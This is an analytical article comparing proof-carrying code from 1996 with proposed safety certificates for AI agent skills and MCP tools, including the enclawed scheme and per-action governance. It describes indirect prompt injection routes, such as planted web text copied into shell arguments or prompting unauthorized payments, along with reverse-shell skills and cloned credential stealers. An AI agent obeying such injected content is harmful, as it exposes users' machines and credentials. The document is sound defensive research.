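# Checkable safety certificates for third-party AI agent tools

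## Agent tools and how proof-carrying code worked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading files, running commands or sending messages, and uses each result to choose the next action. The model itself produces only text. The software around it, called the host (e.g. Claude Code or Codex CLI), keeps the conversation history, loads extensions and carries out the actions the model requests. Strangers publish many of these extensions on open registries, and an extension often runs with all the access its user has.

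An agent tool is any third-party extension that lets an agent act or fetch information. Using one raises the old computer security problem of how to run code from someone the machine's owner has no reason to trust. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) gave one answer for ordinary programs, which they named proof-carrying code. The programmer attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the receiving machine's rules, and the machine checks the proof before running the program. Whether agent tools can ship with a comparable guarantee depends on what happens when an agent uses a tool and on exactly what the 1996 proofs established.

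### From the model's request to the machine

A tool call is a structured request from the model to run a named operation with given arguments. Many tool calls today involve a skill, a folder that contains written instructions for the model in a SKILL.md file and often some scripts. Claude Code introduced skills in October 2025, and other hosts soon supported them.

*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the path that a call to a calculator skill follows. The skill's SKILL.md documents the command `python3 scripts/calc.py eval "<expression>"`, where `<expression>` is a blank for the model to fill. When a user asks for 17% of 2,340, the model has these instructions in its context, so it fills the blank with `2340*0.17` and emits a tool call to run the command. The host passes the command to a shell, the program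 that interprets typed commands, and the shell starts the script with the user's privileges. The script prints 397.8. The host captures everything the script printed, including error messages, and inserts it into the conversation, where the model reads it like any other text and writes its answer.

The user sees only a question and a number, and a malicious script can produce the same number. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real skill that presented itself as a calculator but contained a reverse shell, which is code that connects to an attacker's server and gives the attacker full interactive control of the machine. A script written without malice can be dangerous too. If the calculator passes its argument to Python's `eval`, which executes a string as code, then anyone who can influence the argument can run a program on the user's computer.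 An attacker can do this without touching the skill, by planting text in a web page or email that the agent will read and getting the model to copy that text into the argument. This is usually called indirect prompt injection.

Calls to an MCP server take a slightly different route. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from late 2024. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes how the host finds a tool call in the model's output and a client component inside the host turns it into a message in a standard format (JSON-RPC). The host then applies its policy or asks the user for approval, and only after that does the server receive the request and act on it. The model never connects to the server directly. Some servers run as local processes on the user's machine. Others run on machines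 that someone else administers, so the user's computer never holds the code that carries out the request.

### How often tools are bad

Published counts of bad skills range from a fraction of a percent to a quarter, largely because the studies count different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used the broadest definition and found at least one vulnerability pattern in 26.1% of 31,132 skills, though about 13% of its detector's alarms were false, according to the precision reported in *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026). Liu and colleagues looked for malicious skills. They selected 4,287 suspicious skills from 98,380, ran them in isolated containers stocked with decoy credentials, and confirmed 157 as malicious, more than half of them the work of one actor. Because they ran only the skills flagged by a first screen, 157 is a minimum. *Technical Report* (2026), from the security vendor Snyk,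 counted 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, a much higher rate. For *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), Pandey, Singh and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Metano Labs, had language models judge 6,309 listings with a proprietary rubric, which classified 206 as malicious and 132 as suspicious. About a third of the listings with any sign of threat were openly published as hacking tools. Li and colleagues looked for honest mistakes, and their count relies most on human review. They screened all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, the largest public registry, reviewed 848 code alarms by hand, and confirmed 315 skills in which a script can execute the agent's input as a command or as code.

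So outright malice and exploitable code are both uncommon. Vetting is still worthwhile because a single bad skill can reach so much. Half the listings in Pandey and colleagues' sample had evidence that they could run shell commands, and a shell gives access to nearly everything else.

### Signatures, scans and certificates

A digital signature establishes who published a tool and that nobody altered it in transit, but not how the tool behaves. Necula and Lee pointed out in 1996 that a publisher can sign an unsafe program just as easily as a safe one. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula adds that trusted people make errors, as do the compilers they write, and that trusted people sometimes act maliciously. The 315 flawed skills on ClawHub illustrate the problem, since their authors meant no harm and could have signed every one in good faith.

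A clean scan shows that a particular scanner did not find the patterns it looks for. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), ClawHub scans skills after publication using VirusTotal's database of known malware and a language model that reads the code. Malice is hard to detect because the same operation can be innocent or hostile. A script that reads environment variables may be loading its configuration or stealing passwords. Liu and colleagues found that at most 1.1% of the alarms from the best purely static method they tried correctly identified malice. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that the marketplaces' own scans flag 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The catalogues differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the scanners. Results can also vary when the same scanner is run twice. When Pandey and colleagues rescanned 89 listings, the verdict was the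 same 84% of the time.

Scans for outdated components can also flag flaws that the agent's input cannot reach. Li and colleagues found that 49.6% of the skills whose dependencies they could resolve relied on a software version with a publicly known flaw. The agent's input could reach the flawed function in only 3.0% of those skills. A clean scan also covers only the version scanned. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, from August 2026, reports findings by the security firm Zenity Labs that attackers cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of such skills had 1.7 million downloads.

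A certificate is evidence, shipped with the tool, that a program can check to confirm a stated property without trusting the tool's author. A valid certificate for the property "this script never opens a network connection" would rule out the reverse shell in the fake calculator, however well the author hid the payload. It would not show whether the calculator multiplies correctly, because a certificate covers only the stated property. The term goes back to work on proof-carrying code. Mobius' *Proof Carrying Code*, a research project's introduction to the subject, uses "certificate" as another word for the proof shipped with a program.

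A skill's author may list the tools it uses in the header of SKILL.md. Listing a tool only switches off its confirmation prompts. The list doesn't restrict what the skill can do, and no part of the system checks it against the code. Pandey and colleagues found that 770 of 6,061 skills with a readable header included the list, and that 59% of those understated what their files could do. The skill authors may well have been careless rather than dishonest, but a user who reads such a list still has only the author's word, which is the position kernel designers of the 1990s wanted to escape.

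### How a program carries a proof

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and code that runs inside it can read and overwrite any memory on the machine. An application can sometimes run much faster if it places a small routine of its own in the kernel. In 1996, the known ways to allow this safely all had drawbacks. The kernel could interpret the routine one instruction at a time and check each step, insert extra checks into it, or accept only routines written in a safe programming language and compiled by a trusted compiler.

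Necula and Lee moved the work of showing that a program is safe from the receiver of the code to its producer. The producer finds a proof once, which can be very hard, and every receiver checks it. Checking is easy because each step of the proof comes with the rule that justifies it, and the checker only has to confirm that the rule fits.

The receiver first publishes a safety policy, the precise rule that incoming code must obey. The policy has three parts. The first is a generator, a procedure that computes a logical formula from a program. The second is a set of proof rules for ordinary logic and arithmetic on 64-bit machine words. The third is a precondition, which describes the state of registers and memory when the kernel calls the code.

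A program is safe if it never gets stuck on an imaginary processor. This processor executes the same instructions as the real one (a DEC Alpha chip), but it tests every memory access first and gets stuck if the test fails. Necula and Lee proved that if the formula has a proof under the policy's rules, then the program never gets stuck when started in any state that satisfies the precondition. The real chip performs none of these tests, and a program with such a proof doesn't need them because every one would succeed.

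The generator works through the program from the last instruction to the first, and its rules are mechanical:

- For a load from address *a*, it adds the condition rd(*a*), "it is safe to read address *a*".
- For a store to address *a*, it adds wr(*a*), "it is safe to write address *a*".
- For arithmetic, it replaces the result register, in the formula built so far, with the expression that the instruction computes.
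- For a branch, it produces two implications, one for each way the program can go.

The producer runs the generator, proves the resulting formula and ships the proof with the code. The receiver runs its own copy of the generator on the code it received and checks that the enclosed proof proves the resulting formula. Tampering with the code will almost always change the formula, so the old proof no longer matches. If someone changes the code, or both the code and the proof, and validation still succeeds, the same theorem guarantees that the altered program is safe. The scheme needs no cryptographic keys or outside authority.

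### A read that stays inside a packet

A packet filter is a short routine that inspects each incoming network packet and decides whether an application wants it. Necula and Lee used a policy in which register r1 holds the packet's address and r2 its length in bytes. Leaving out the parts about scratch memory and valid register values, the precondition comes to this:

- r2 ≥ 64 (the shortest Ethernet packet has 64 bytes).
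- For every *i*, if 0 ≤ *i* < r2 and *i* is a multiple of 8, then rd(r1 + *i*).

Now consider a fragment of a filter that loads the eight bytes at offset 8 and returns.

```
LDQ r4, 8(r1)     ; load 8 bytes from address r1 + 8 into r4
RET               ; return
```

The generator works backward from the return, which adds nothing, to the load, which adds rd(r1 + 8). The formula to prove is that, for all values of the registers and all contents of memory, the precondition implies rd(r1 + 8). The proof sets *i* = 8 in the second line of the precondition and shows that the three requirements hold: 8 is not negative, 8 is less than r2 because r2 is at least 64, and 8 is a multiple of 8. The read is therefore safe for every packet, even though the filter contains no bounds check.

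If the offset is changed to 64, the proof fails. The precondition guarantees only r2 ≥ 64, but the rule for reading requires 64 < r2, so a packet of exactly 64 bytes meets the precondition and breaks the rule. The author can fix this by adding a test of the packet's length before the read.

```
    SUBQ r2, 64, r5   ; r5 = length - 64
    BEQ  r5, L1       ; if that is zero, skip the load
    LDQ  r4, 64(r1)   ; load 8 bytes from offset 64
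L1: RET
```

With the branch, the condition requires rd(r1 + 64) only if r2 − 64 ≠ 0. Since r2 ≥ 64 and r2 ≠ 64 together imply r2 > 64, the condition can be proved. The author has added one run-time check, in the only place that needs it.

The load fetches eight bytes, and the precondition allows it whenever its first byte lies inside the packet. With a 65-byte packet, the repaired program reads seven bytes past the end, and its proof is still valid. Those bytes are presumably harmless padding, but the policy's author had to make sure of that. If they were not harmless, no proof about the filter would have revealed the problem, and this limitation matters for certificates in general.

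Policies can cover much more than memory bounds. In another example from the same paper, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word, and the policy lets a program overwrite the data word only if the tag is not zero. Validating the proof for a seven-instruction program took 1.4 milliseconds. The checker is only about five pages of C because Necula and Lee wrote the proofs in the Edinburgh Logical Framework, a formal language in which a proof is correct exactly when it passes a type check of the kind compilers routinely perform.

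### The packet-filter experiment

To test whether this was practical, Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters by hand in assembly language and certified them. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. It also protected certain registers and required every branch to go forward, so that a filter always terminates.

| Filter | What it accepts | Instructions | Code with proof (bytes) | Validation time (microseconds) |
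|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 780 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1,070 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2,350 |
| 4 | TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1,710 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code they covered. The kernel validated each proof once, when it loaded the filter, and needed at most 25 kilobytes of working memory to do so.

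The comparison used 200,000 packets from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon, replayed on a 175-megahertz workstation. Filters for the Berkeley Packet Filter, the standard interpreted system, took about ten times as long per packet as the certified filters. The certified filters ran about 25% faster than versions protected by software fault isolation, a sandboxing method that inserts checks before memory operations. They were also faster than versions written in the safe subset of the language Modula-3. Modula-3's type system could not express that a packet always has at least 64 bytes, so the compiler left in some unnecessary bounds checks.

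But validation took time at the start. Filter 4 made up that time after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with the sandbox. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even the longest of these took less than half a minute.

The inventors took these measurements themselves. The 25% figure isolates the overhead of run-time checks fairly well because the sandboxed filters started from the same hand-written assembly code, although the sandbox could not enforce quite the same policy and guarded a fixed 2,048-byte block instead of the exact packet. The gap to Modula-3 combines the overhead of checks with the difference between a skilled human and a 1990s compiler. This speed matters little for agent tools, since a call that waits seconds for a model gains nothing from saving a microsecond. The guarantee that the receiver had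 before the first instruction ran is the part worth carrying over.

Necula and Lee acknowledged that producing the proofs was the weak part of the scheme. Their theorem prover, which they described as a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds per filter when it needed no help. When it failed, the programmer had to add another fact of arithmetic. Loops were harder because the prover needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, and their system could not find invariants automatically. They tried one routine with a loop, a 39-instruction network checksum, and wrote the invariant by hand. The resulting 1,610-byte package validated in 3.6 milliseconds and ran twice as fast as the operating system's own C version. In principle, proofs can also grow exponentially with the length of a program, although none of their examples did.

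In 1998 Necula and Lee applied proof-carrying code to mobile agents, which were programs that travelled between machines to do a job for their owners. One such agent, described in *Security for Mobile Agents*, visits the websites of competing airlines. These agents did not use language models, but their hosts faced much the same problem as hosts do today, which was whether to run a stranger's program. Necula and Lee considered policies that included rules about which data an agent may access and limits on the resources it may use.

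### What the scheme relied on

Every instruction in a certified filter had one fixed meaning. The generator could turn a load into the condition rd(*a*) because the processor manual defines what a load does. The scripts in a skill also have fixed meanings, though messier ones, but SKILL.md is English prose. Its effect depends on which model reads it and in what context, and no rule maps its sentences to formulas. Of the 48,682 skills that Li and colleagues collected, 44.3% contained executable code. The rest were only text, so a generator would have had nothing to translate into conditions.

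In proof-carrying code, the receiver wrote the safety policy. Kernel designers knew which memory mattered and published one policy that every producer had to meet. Necula and Lee did suggest that a producer might propose its own policy, provided the receiver could first establish that it implied some basic notion of safety. An agent skill's author knows what the skill needs, while the user knows what is worth protecting but has probably never written a formal policy. If the author supplies both the code and the property to be proved, a valid proof may show very little.

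The trusted base, meaning the software and people that must be right for the guarantee to hold, was small enough to inspect. Necula's 1997 paper lists two things the receiver has to trust: the implementation of a simple validation algorithm and the soundness of its own policy. The policy can grow, however. In a later textbook chapter, also titled *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula mentions that the policy for Java's type system took about 150 proof rules, and a mistake in any one of them could let a false proof through. A stricter variant, foundational proof-carrying code, minimizes the trusted verifier and leaves almost all the work to the producer, who must supply far more detailed proofs.

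The property also concerned only the code. The kernel called a filter in a state that the precondition described, and the filter's instructions determined everything that mattered after that. With an agent tool, much that matters happens before the tool's code starts. Li and colleagues tested this by giving a live agent 200 skills that their scanner had flagged, together with outside content that contained an attacker's command. The command ran in 48.5% of the cases, nearly always in the agent's own shell, which expanded the poisoned argument while preparing to launch the skill. It reached a flaw in the skill itself in 5.0% of the cases, and a flawless proof about the skill's code would have covered only those. The agent used gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current models, but the route through the shell does not depend on the model's age.

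## The case for shipping a proof with each tool

Many hosts protect their users by asking for approval before the agent does something drastic. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) argues that this stops working at scale. A host that knows nothing reliable about a skill has to ask about every action it cannot undo, and people who see many such prompts soon approve all of them. Metere doesn't measure this effect, but it is easy to believe. Metere proposes examining each skill before the agent starts, recording how thorough that was, and asking people only about actions the examination didn't cover.

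There is a good argument for shipping a proof with each tool. A skill's scripts are ordinary programs, so software can work out in advance everything they might do. Nobody can predict what a language model will request, but the host sees each request before it is carried out and can refuse anything the skill didn't declare. Together, the analysis and the refusals confine the skill to its declared permissions, whatever the model requests. Because the analysis happens before the first run, it can also stop a payload designed to lie dormant for months. It would catch careless mistakes too, which probably caused many of the understated tool lists that Pandey and colleagues found.

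*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes an open-source host that implements the approach, a hardened version of the personal assistant OpenClaw. The theorems are in a companion paper. Metere has a commercial interest in the approach, since the host's publisher also sells a proprietary product built on top of it. All the test results below come from the developer.

### Four levels of verification

Every skill in this scheme has a signed manifest that lists its declared permissions, signer, version, data confidentiality and verification level. There are nine possible permissions: contacting a named server, reading files under a path, changing a file in a way the host can roll back, changing a file in a way the host can't roll back, calling a named tool, starting a process, publishing to an outside channel, making a payment, and changing the structure of a database.

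A change counts as reversible if the host holds it in a buffer, from which the host can undo it. The host makes reversible changes without asking anyone. An email, a payment or a file write that bypasses the buffer is irreversible, and the verification level determines what happens to such calls.

| Level | What stands behind it | Irreversible call within the declared permissions | Irreversible call outside them |
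|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | Host asks a human | Host asks a human |
| Declared | An authorised signer has read the skill and vouches for its permission list | Host approves and logs it | Operator's approval policy decides, and may ask a human |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with hostile agents | As for "declared", and the host checks its log against the world during the session | As for "declared" |
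| Formal | A machine-checkable proof of containment | As for "tested" | As for "tested" |

Nearly all of the reduction in user prompts comes at the "declared" level, which rests on a reviewer's signature. Moving from "tested" to "formal" changes nothing while the agent runs, and Metere says the difference lies in offline trust. The proof therefore gives the operator a better reason to let an extension run with fewer prompts, but doesn't reduce them further. The level can also affect whether an extension loads, because enclawed's strict mode refuses any extension that declares network access unless it has reached "tested".

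Metere's treatment of undeclared calls is less settled than the table suggests. In one place they go to the operator's approval policy, and in another the host denies them outright. The formalism assumes outright denial.

A signer can vouch for a skill only up to the level the operator has authorised. Levels are fixed before the session begins. If the agent tries to edit a loaded skill, the host treats the edit as an irreversible action. An approved edit produces a new skill, which must be verified before the next session.

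### A script with fixed meaning and a model without one

The scripts and the model need separate treatment because a proof can only cover behaviour that someone can describe. The rules of a script's language determine what it does, but no such rules exist for what a model does with SKILL.md.

The scheme therefore treats the model as an adversary that may request any call, in any order. If containment holds against such an adversary, it also holds for a model following an injected instruction and for any model the user switches to later. The alternative would be to treat the model as a probability distribution over requests and prove that violations are rare. That would require access to the distribution, which closed models don't expose, and an attacker could still search for the rare cases.

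### Working out what a script could do

The static analysis computes, for each script, a set of effects that includes everything the script could ever do. An effect is a permission paired with a description of its target. Consider this script:

```
if refresh:
    page = requests.get("https://rates.example.com/today").text
    open("./.cache/rates", "w").write(page)
print(open("./.cache/rates").read())
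```

The analyser has a table of rules for library functions. The rule for `requests.get` adds "contact rates.example.com". The rule for opening a file in write mode adds "irreversible write to ./.cache/rates", and the last line adds a read of the same file. The analyser combines the effects of both branches, so it includes the download and the write even if `refresh` is never true. For a loop, it applies its rules repeatedly until the set of effects stops growing, using coarser descriptions if needed to reach that point.

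When the analyser cannot tell what a construct does, it assumes the construct can have every possible effect. It does this when a script calls `eval` or imports a module whose name is computed at run time. It does the same when a script starts another program, unless that program is part of the skill and the analyser has covered it too. The skill passes if its declared permissions cover every effect the analyser reports. This kind of analysis is sound, meaning that it may report effects that never occur but, if its rules are correct, cannot miss one that does.

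The calculator skill that passes its argument to `eval` would fail this check. Many of the 315 flawed skills that Li and colleagues confirmed would probably fail too, since their scripts execute the agent's input as code or commands. Developers would have to rewrite these skills, which seems a reasonable requirement. The calculator, for example, could use a small parser that accepts only arithmetic. However, the check does not help with skills that contain only text. They pass automatically because they have no scripts, and they make up more than half the skills on ClawHub.

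Bhardwaj (2026) proposed a sound analysis for skills before enclawed did, in a system called SkillFortify.

### An entry point that rejects undeclared calls

The host needs some function that receives the model's tool calls and carries them out. In the scheme, that function has a refinement type, which is an ordinary type with a condition attached. If *P* is the set of declared permissions, the function accepts only

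{ *c* : a tool call | the permission that *c* needs is in *P* }.

A compiler that supports such types refuses to build the host unless every piece of code that hands over a call has first established the condition. Suppose a poisoned web page persuades the model to request a payment while it is using a search skill. The search skill never declared payments, so the request goes nowhere. (Metere also uses the short list of accepted calls to bound how much information a single call can leak.)

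The released version instead uses a function that, as Metere describes it, throws an error at run time when it receives an undeclared call. That stops the call just as well, but the compiler has not shown that the function is the only way to reach the machine, so someone has to confirm that by reading the host's code. In practice, this part of the "proof" is a check on each action as it happens, which advocates of such checks present as an alternative to certificates.

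The scheme's claim that permissions cannot pass between skills also needs qualification. The host enforces a separate permission list for each skill, but one model reads the instructions of all the loaded skills. Hostile text in a skill that is not allowed to make payments can cause the model to pay through another skill that is. If the model might request anything, it is limited only by the combined permissions of all the loaded skills.

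### The audit rule and the search for violations

The remaining method concerns the host's log, for which Metere defines a rule called the biconditional criterion. The rule covers a set of files or other objects that the agent can change. Comparing their state before and after a run gives a list of changes, each written as a pair of the operation and its target. The log gives a second list, with the same kind of pair for each irreversible action that the host approved and recorded as successful. The run passes if the two lists match, counting repeats.

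A mismatch reveals four kinds of failure: a change that nobody approved, a log entry for something that never happened, an approved action that silently failed, and an approved action that hit the wrong target, such as when the host approves the deletion of one file and another disappears.

Metere tested the rule in 27,000 simulated runs, with between 10 and 200 files and two to eight agents. A fifth of the runs were clean, and in the rest the software planted one of the four failures. The rule raised no false alarms and missed nothing. This is good evidence that the software compares lists correctly, but it shows little else, because the rule catches all four planted failures by definition. In another experiment, ten families of language models wrote attacks. The open-source version caught 76.3% of 4,816 adversarial payloads and raised no false alarms on the 4,908 legitimate ones. Metere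 attributes the misses to payloads that contained no real fault, such as refusals and malformed requests, and reports perfect detection on the rest, which is close to true by definition.

The host can apply the rule only after a change has happened. To get some assurance in advance, the scheme uses bounded model checking, a search through every possible sequence of calls up to a fixed length *K*. At each step the model can use one of the skill's *n* declared permissions, or the step can have one further outcome (presumably a refusal), so the number of sequences is

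(*n* + 1)^*K*.

With ten permissions and *K* = 8, there are 11^8 sequences, or about 2.1 × 10^8, which a computer can check in seconds. The released software defaults to 8. The theory, however, uses about 100 calls, the typical capacity of the host's buffer, and 11^100 is around 10^104. An automated solver could in principle cover sequences that long, because it can rule out huge families of them at once, but the release doesn't include one and checks each sequence individually.

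The host still checks the audit rule in longer sessions, each time it empties the buffer. But these checks detect violations only after they happen, and the host can't recall an email that a tool has already sent.

A more basic limit is that the released software identifies each search only by the permission list and the length bound. Two skills with the same permissions therefore get the same search, even if one has harmless scripts and the other has hostile ones. A clean result applies only to a model of the host's approval and logging policy, so it can't show whether a particular skill is safe.

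### What the composition theorem proves

The composition theorem combines the methods. It assumes that

- the static analysis of every script finds only effects in *P*,
- the host's entry point accepts only calls in *P*,
- the search finds no violation of the audit rule up to its bound, and
- the host checks the audit rule whenever it empties its buffer.

It concludes that the skill never goes beyond *P* in any session the host admits. The proof divides the permissions that appear in a session τ into those from the model's calls and those from the scripts' effects:

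used(τ) = calls(τ) ∪ effects(τ).

The static analysis guarantees that effects(τ) ⊆ *P*. The entry point guarantees that no call outside *P* reaches the machine, and the proof derives calls(τ) ⊆ *P* from this.

That inference doesn't follow, because a session's trace by definition includes the calls that the host denied. Suppose a skill declares only the permission to read files, and the model requests a payment. The host refuses, but the request is still in the trace. So calls(τ) contains "pay", which is not in *P*, and the theorem as stated is false.

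The inference is easily made valid by restricting calls(τ) to the calls that the host carried out. This loses little, because a refused payment does no harm. The argument then no longer needs the search, because the static analysis and the entry point are enough to show that executed effects are contained, whatever the length of the session. The gap between 8 calls and 100 therefore weakens only the assurance about the log.

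The quality of the static analysis matters much more, because the scripts' half of the theorem rests on it entirely.

### The evidence files and a worked example

A skill at the "formal" level ships with four extra files. `static.json` lists the effects the analysis found in each script. `types.proof.json` records the result for the typed entry point, and `smt.unsat.json` records the result of the search. The last file, `manifest.attest.json`, lists the hashes of the other three and carries the signature of someone authorized to vouch for that level.

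When the host starts, it goes through these steps:

1. It verifies the signature on the manifest and the skill's content.
2. It confirms that the signer of the evidence may attest to "formal".
3. It runs the static analysis again on the scripts as they now stand, and compares the result with the shipped one.
4. It checks the entry point against the declared permissions again.
5. It repeats the search.

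If an author adds a network call to a script after signing, the content no longer matches the signature, and the fresh analysis differs from the recorded one. Metere says enclawed then refuses to load the skill. The written design is inconsistent on this point, and in one place it lowers the skill to "declared" instead. That would be an odd penalty, because the host still approves declared actions at that level without asking anyone.

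The worked example is a skill that fetches web pages and summarises them. Its manifest declares permission to contact servers under example.com and to read from a cache folder. Its Python script downloads a page, saves it in the cache and reads it back. The analysis finds three effects, including the write to the cache, which the manifest does not declare and a reviewer could easily have missed.

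The operator can now rewrite the script or add the write to the manifest. In the example the operator adds it, which is often easier but is also how permission lists become too broad. The entry point then passes, a solver called Z3 finds no violation in sessions of up to 100 calls, and an authorised signer signs the evidence. Z3's search is the slowest step and takes a few seconds. If a page later tells the agent to email the user's files, the agent cannot do so through this skill, because the skill has no permission to publish anything.

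The example shows the scheme's practical appeal, but it labels the write to the cache as reversible, which is wrong unless the script saves its file through the host. Under the analyser's own rule, opening a file in write mode is irreversible, and a Python script that writes straight to disk bypasses the host's buffer. If the label is wrong, the operator will have approved the write believing that the host could roll it back, when it can't.

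### What the released analyser can guarantee

The theorem requires an analyser that never misses an effect. Metere describes the released module as computing a sound over-approximation, but the module matches regular expressions against the text of the scripts. This can find `requests.get(` in a file, but it may miss the same function if the script renames it, passes it to another function or looks it up in a dictionary. A longer list of patterns would catch more of these cases but wouldn't prove that none remain.

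The release has 53 unit tests, all of which pass. They show, among other things, that the patterns match what their author intended and that the checker detects altered evidence files, but they can't show that the list of patterns is complete.

Operators can plug in a stronger analyser, such as Semgrep, which the worked example uses. But Semgrep's documentation lists "No soundness guarantees" among its design trade-offs, and according to that documentation the tool ignores the effects of functions like `eval`. The scheme needs an analyser that assumes the worst about `eval`. A custom rule could help by flagging every direct use of it, but the underlying analysis would still rely on reasonable guesses where the theorem requires worst-case assumptions.

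The table of library functions can also be wrong, even if the analyser is perfect. Python's `requests.get` follows redirects by default, so a script that requests a page on rates.example.com can end up contacting any server to which that site redirects it. The rule in the example above is therefore slightly wrong. Someone has to write hundreds of such rules correctly and update them as libraries change.

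These gaps would matter less if the host could detect a script's undeclared network traffic at run time. Enclawed has a guard that limits which servers extensions may contact, but it works by replacing networking functions inside the host's JavaScript process. Metere acknowledges that the guard misses native code and child processes that run external programs, and a skill's Python or shell script normally runs as such a child process. Metere tells operators with strict needs to add network controls in the operating system's kernel, which seems to be the minimum for skills with scripts.

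### How far this is proof-carrying code

The scheme is modelled on the packet filters of 1996, whose receiver only had to check a finished proof. Here the host repeats the whole analysis and compares its results with the shipped files. The guarantee depends only on whether the host's own analysis finds undeclared effects, so the author's evidence can't change the outcome. Shipping the bundle would be useful if a proof took hours to find or needed hints from the author, such as loop invariants. Because the analysis takes seconds, the host could analyse every skill at installation instead.

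Much of the evidence is about the host rather than the skill. The typed entry point and the search both verify the host, given a list of permissions. Only `static.json` describes what the skill's own code does. The host's properties are worth proving, but its maintainers could prove them once for everyone instead of having each skill's author ship the same proofs.

The signature requirement departs further from Necula and Lee's design. Their kernel needed no outside authority, so an anonymous author could get code accepted. In enclawed, a skill with flawless evidence still fails if nobody on the operator's list of authorised signers has signed it. The proofs can't replace the signature, because it covers the text of SKILL.md, which no part of the analysis examines. Metere expects the operator, or an automated pipeline acting for the operator, to set the level, so the certificate comes from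 the operator's side.

The trusted base is wide and includes the analyser and its rules, the search program, the signing keys, and every way the host can act on the machine. The program that checks the bundle is only about 350 lines of JavaScript, but it depends on all the rest. The proposed solution, traditional for proof-carrying code, is to name the trusted parts, audit them once and reuse the audit, with formally verified replacements for anyone who wants them. The proofs assume that the host is correct, and a verified host remains future work.

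The attacks that Li and colleagues ran through the agent's own shell show how much can depend on that assumption. In such an attack, the call stays within the declared permissions because the skill is allowed to start its own script, and the script itself does nothing wrong. Containment still fails unless the host passes arguments to scripts without letting a shell interpret them.

### Risks that remain if everything works

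Metere proposes the full procedure, including a proof, only for the few skills that can make payments, alter databases or start processes. Most skills would stay at "tested". Even for skills with a proof, the scheme leaves several risks open, which its documentation describes fairly frankly.

The model can reveal a secret in an ordinary chat message without breaking containment, because sending the message uses no permission. Enclawed scans outgoing text for confidentiality markings, cloud access keys, card numbers and other listed patterns, but Metere calls the scanner a backstop and notes that it cannot recognise paraphrases or unlisted patterns. Information can also leak through side channels such as timing, which the proofs do not cover. Someone else may change a file after the host approves an action but before the action runs. An attacker may also pressure or trick the operator into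 approving a call they should have refused.

The audit rule also checks only operations and their targets. In Metere's example, an approval to add one line to a log file is followed by a write that adds a different line to the same file. The two lists match, so the run passes. A skill with permission to write to a payroll file can likewise enter any salaries and still pass every check in the scheme.

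## The case for checking each action when it happens

Some researchers argue that no certificate issued at publication can settle whether an action is allowed, so the host has to decide each time the agent is about to act. For example, whether a new figure in a payroll file is acceptable depends on whose file it is, who asked for the change and what the employee should earn. Nobody knows these things when an author publishes a skill. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, compare this to banking, where a bank verifies a customer's identity when it opens the account but still screens every later transfer. Both authors work for Pheo, which sells the system they tested, and they tested no competing product.

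### Malicious and forbidden are different things

Taneja and Weber start from *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), which compared three scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub. Koc, Rivera and their colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation, which is behind ClawHub, and for the chip maker NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. Any two scanners both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged. Of all flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner.

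| Scanner | What it examines | Share of all skills flagged | Share of "malicious" skills flagged | Share of "suspicious" skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, using about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services | 7.8% | 72.8% | 12.7% |
| Static analysis | Dangerous patterns in code and text | 6.6% | 12.6% | 12.0% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | Instructions and declared permissions, partly with a language model | 48.7% | 6.8% | 75.3% |

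The registry assigns the labels "malicious" and "suspicious" using a language model, based on the scanners' results and other evidence, such as who published the skill. No human confirmed the labels for the study.

The two headline figures overstate how much the scanners disagree. SkillSpector flags about half of all skills and static analysis flags very few, so their overlap could not have exceeded 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did. It actually flagged 79% of those skills. SkillSpector also accounts for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged. Taneja and Weber withdrew a similar overlap figure of their own for this reason, but they still use the 10.4% as their premise. The last two columns of the table are better evidence that the scanners detect different things, because VirusTotal flagged most of the skills labelled malicious and SkillSpector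 flagged hardly any of them.

Taneja and Weber's more important point is that the scanners all help to judge whether a skill is malicious, but the operator also needs to know whether a particular action is permitted on a particular machine. Their running example is a skill that tells the agent to download the publisher's install script and run it in one step. The script comes from a real company and the skill describes it accurately, so the scanners are right to pass it. A two-person startup may be happy for an agent to run it, while a bank may forbid agents to run any script its staff have not reviewed.

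Koc and colleagues describe a similar case, a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files using the user's existing login session. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but the registry rated it clean because the skill discloses what it does. Whether the copying is acceptable depends on what people said in the meetings and who else can read the files.

### The 705 skills

To count such cases, Taneja and Weber used 66,192 skill versions from the dataset that Koc and colleagues released. All three scanners and the registry's language model rated 29,257 of them clean. Taneja and Weber ran their product's classification rule on the code blocks in those skills' SKILL.md files. It flagged 705 skills that instruct the agent to do something that, on their reading, common security standards forbid. Of these, 658 tell the agent to download and run code. Most of the rest tell it to read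 stored credentials (23 skills) or run a destructive command (20).

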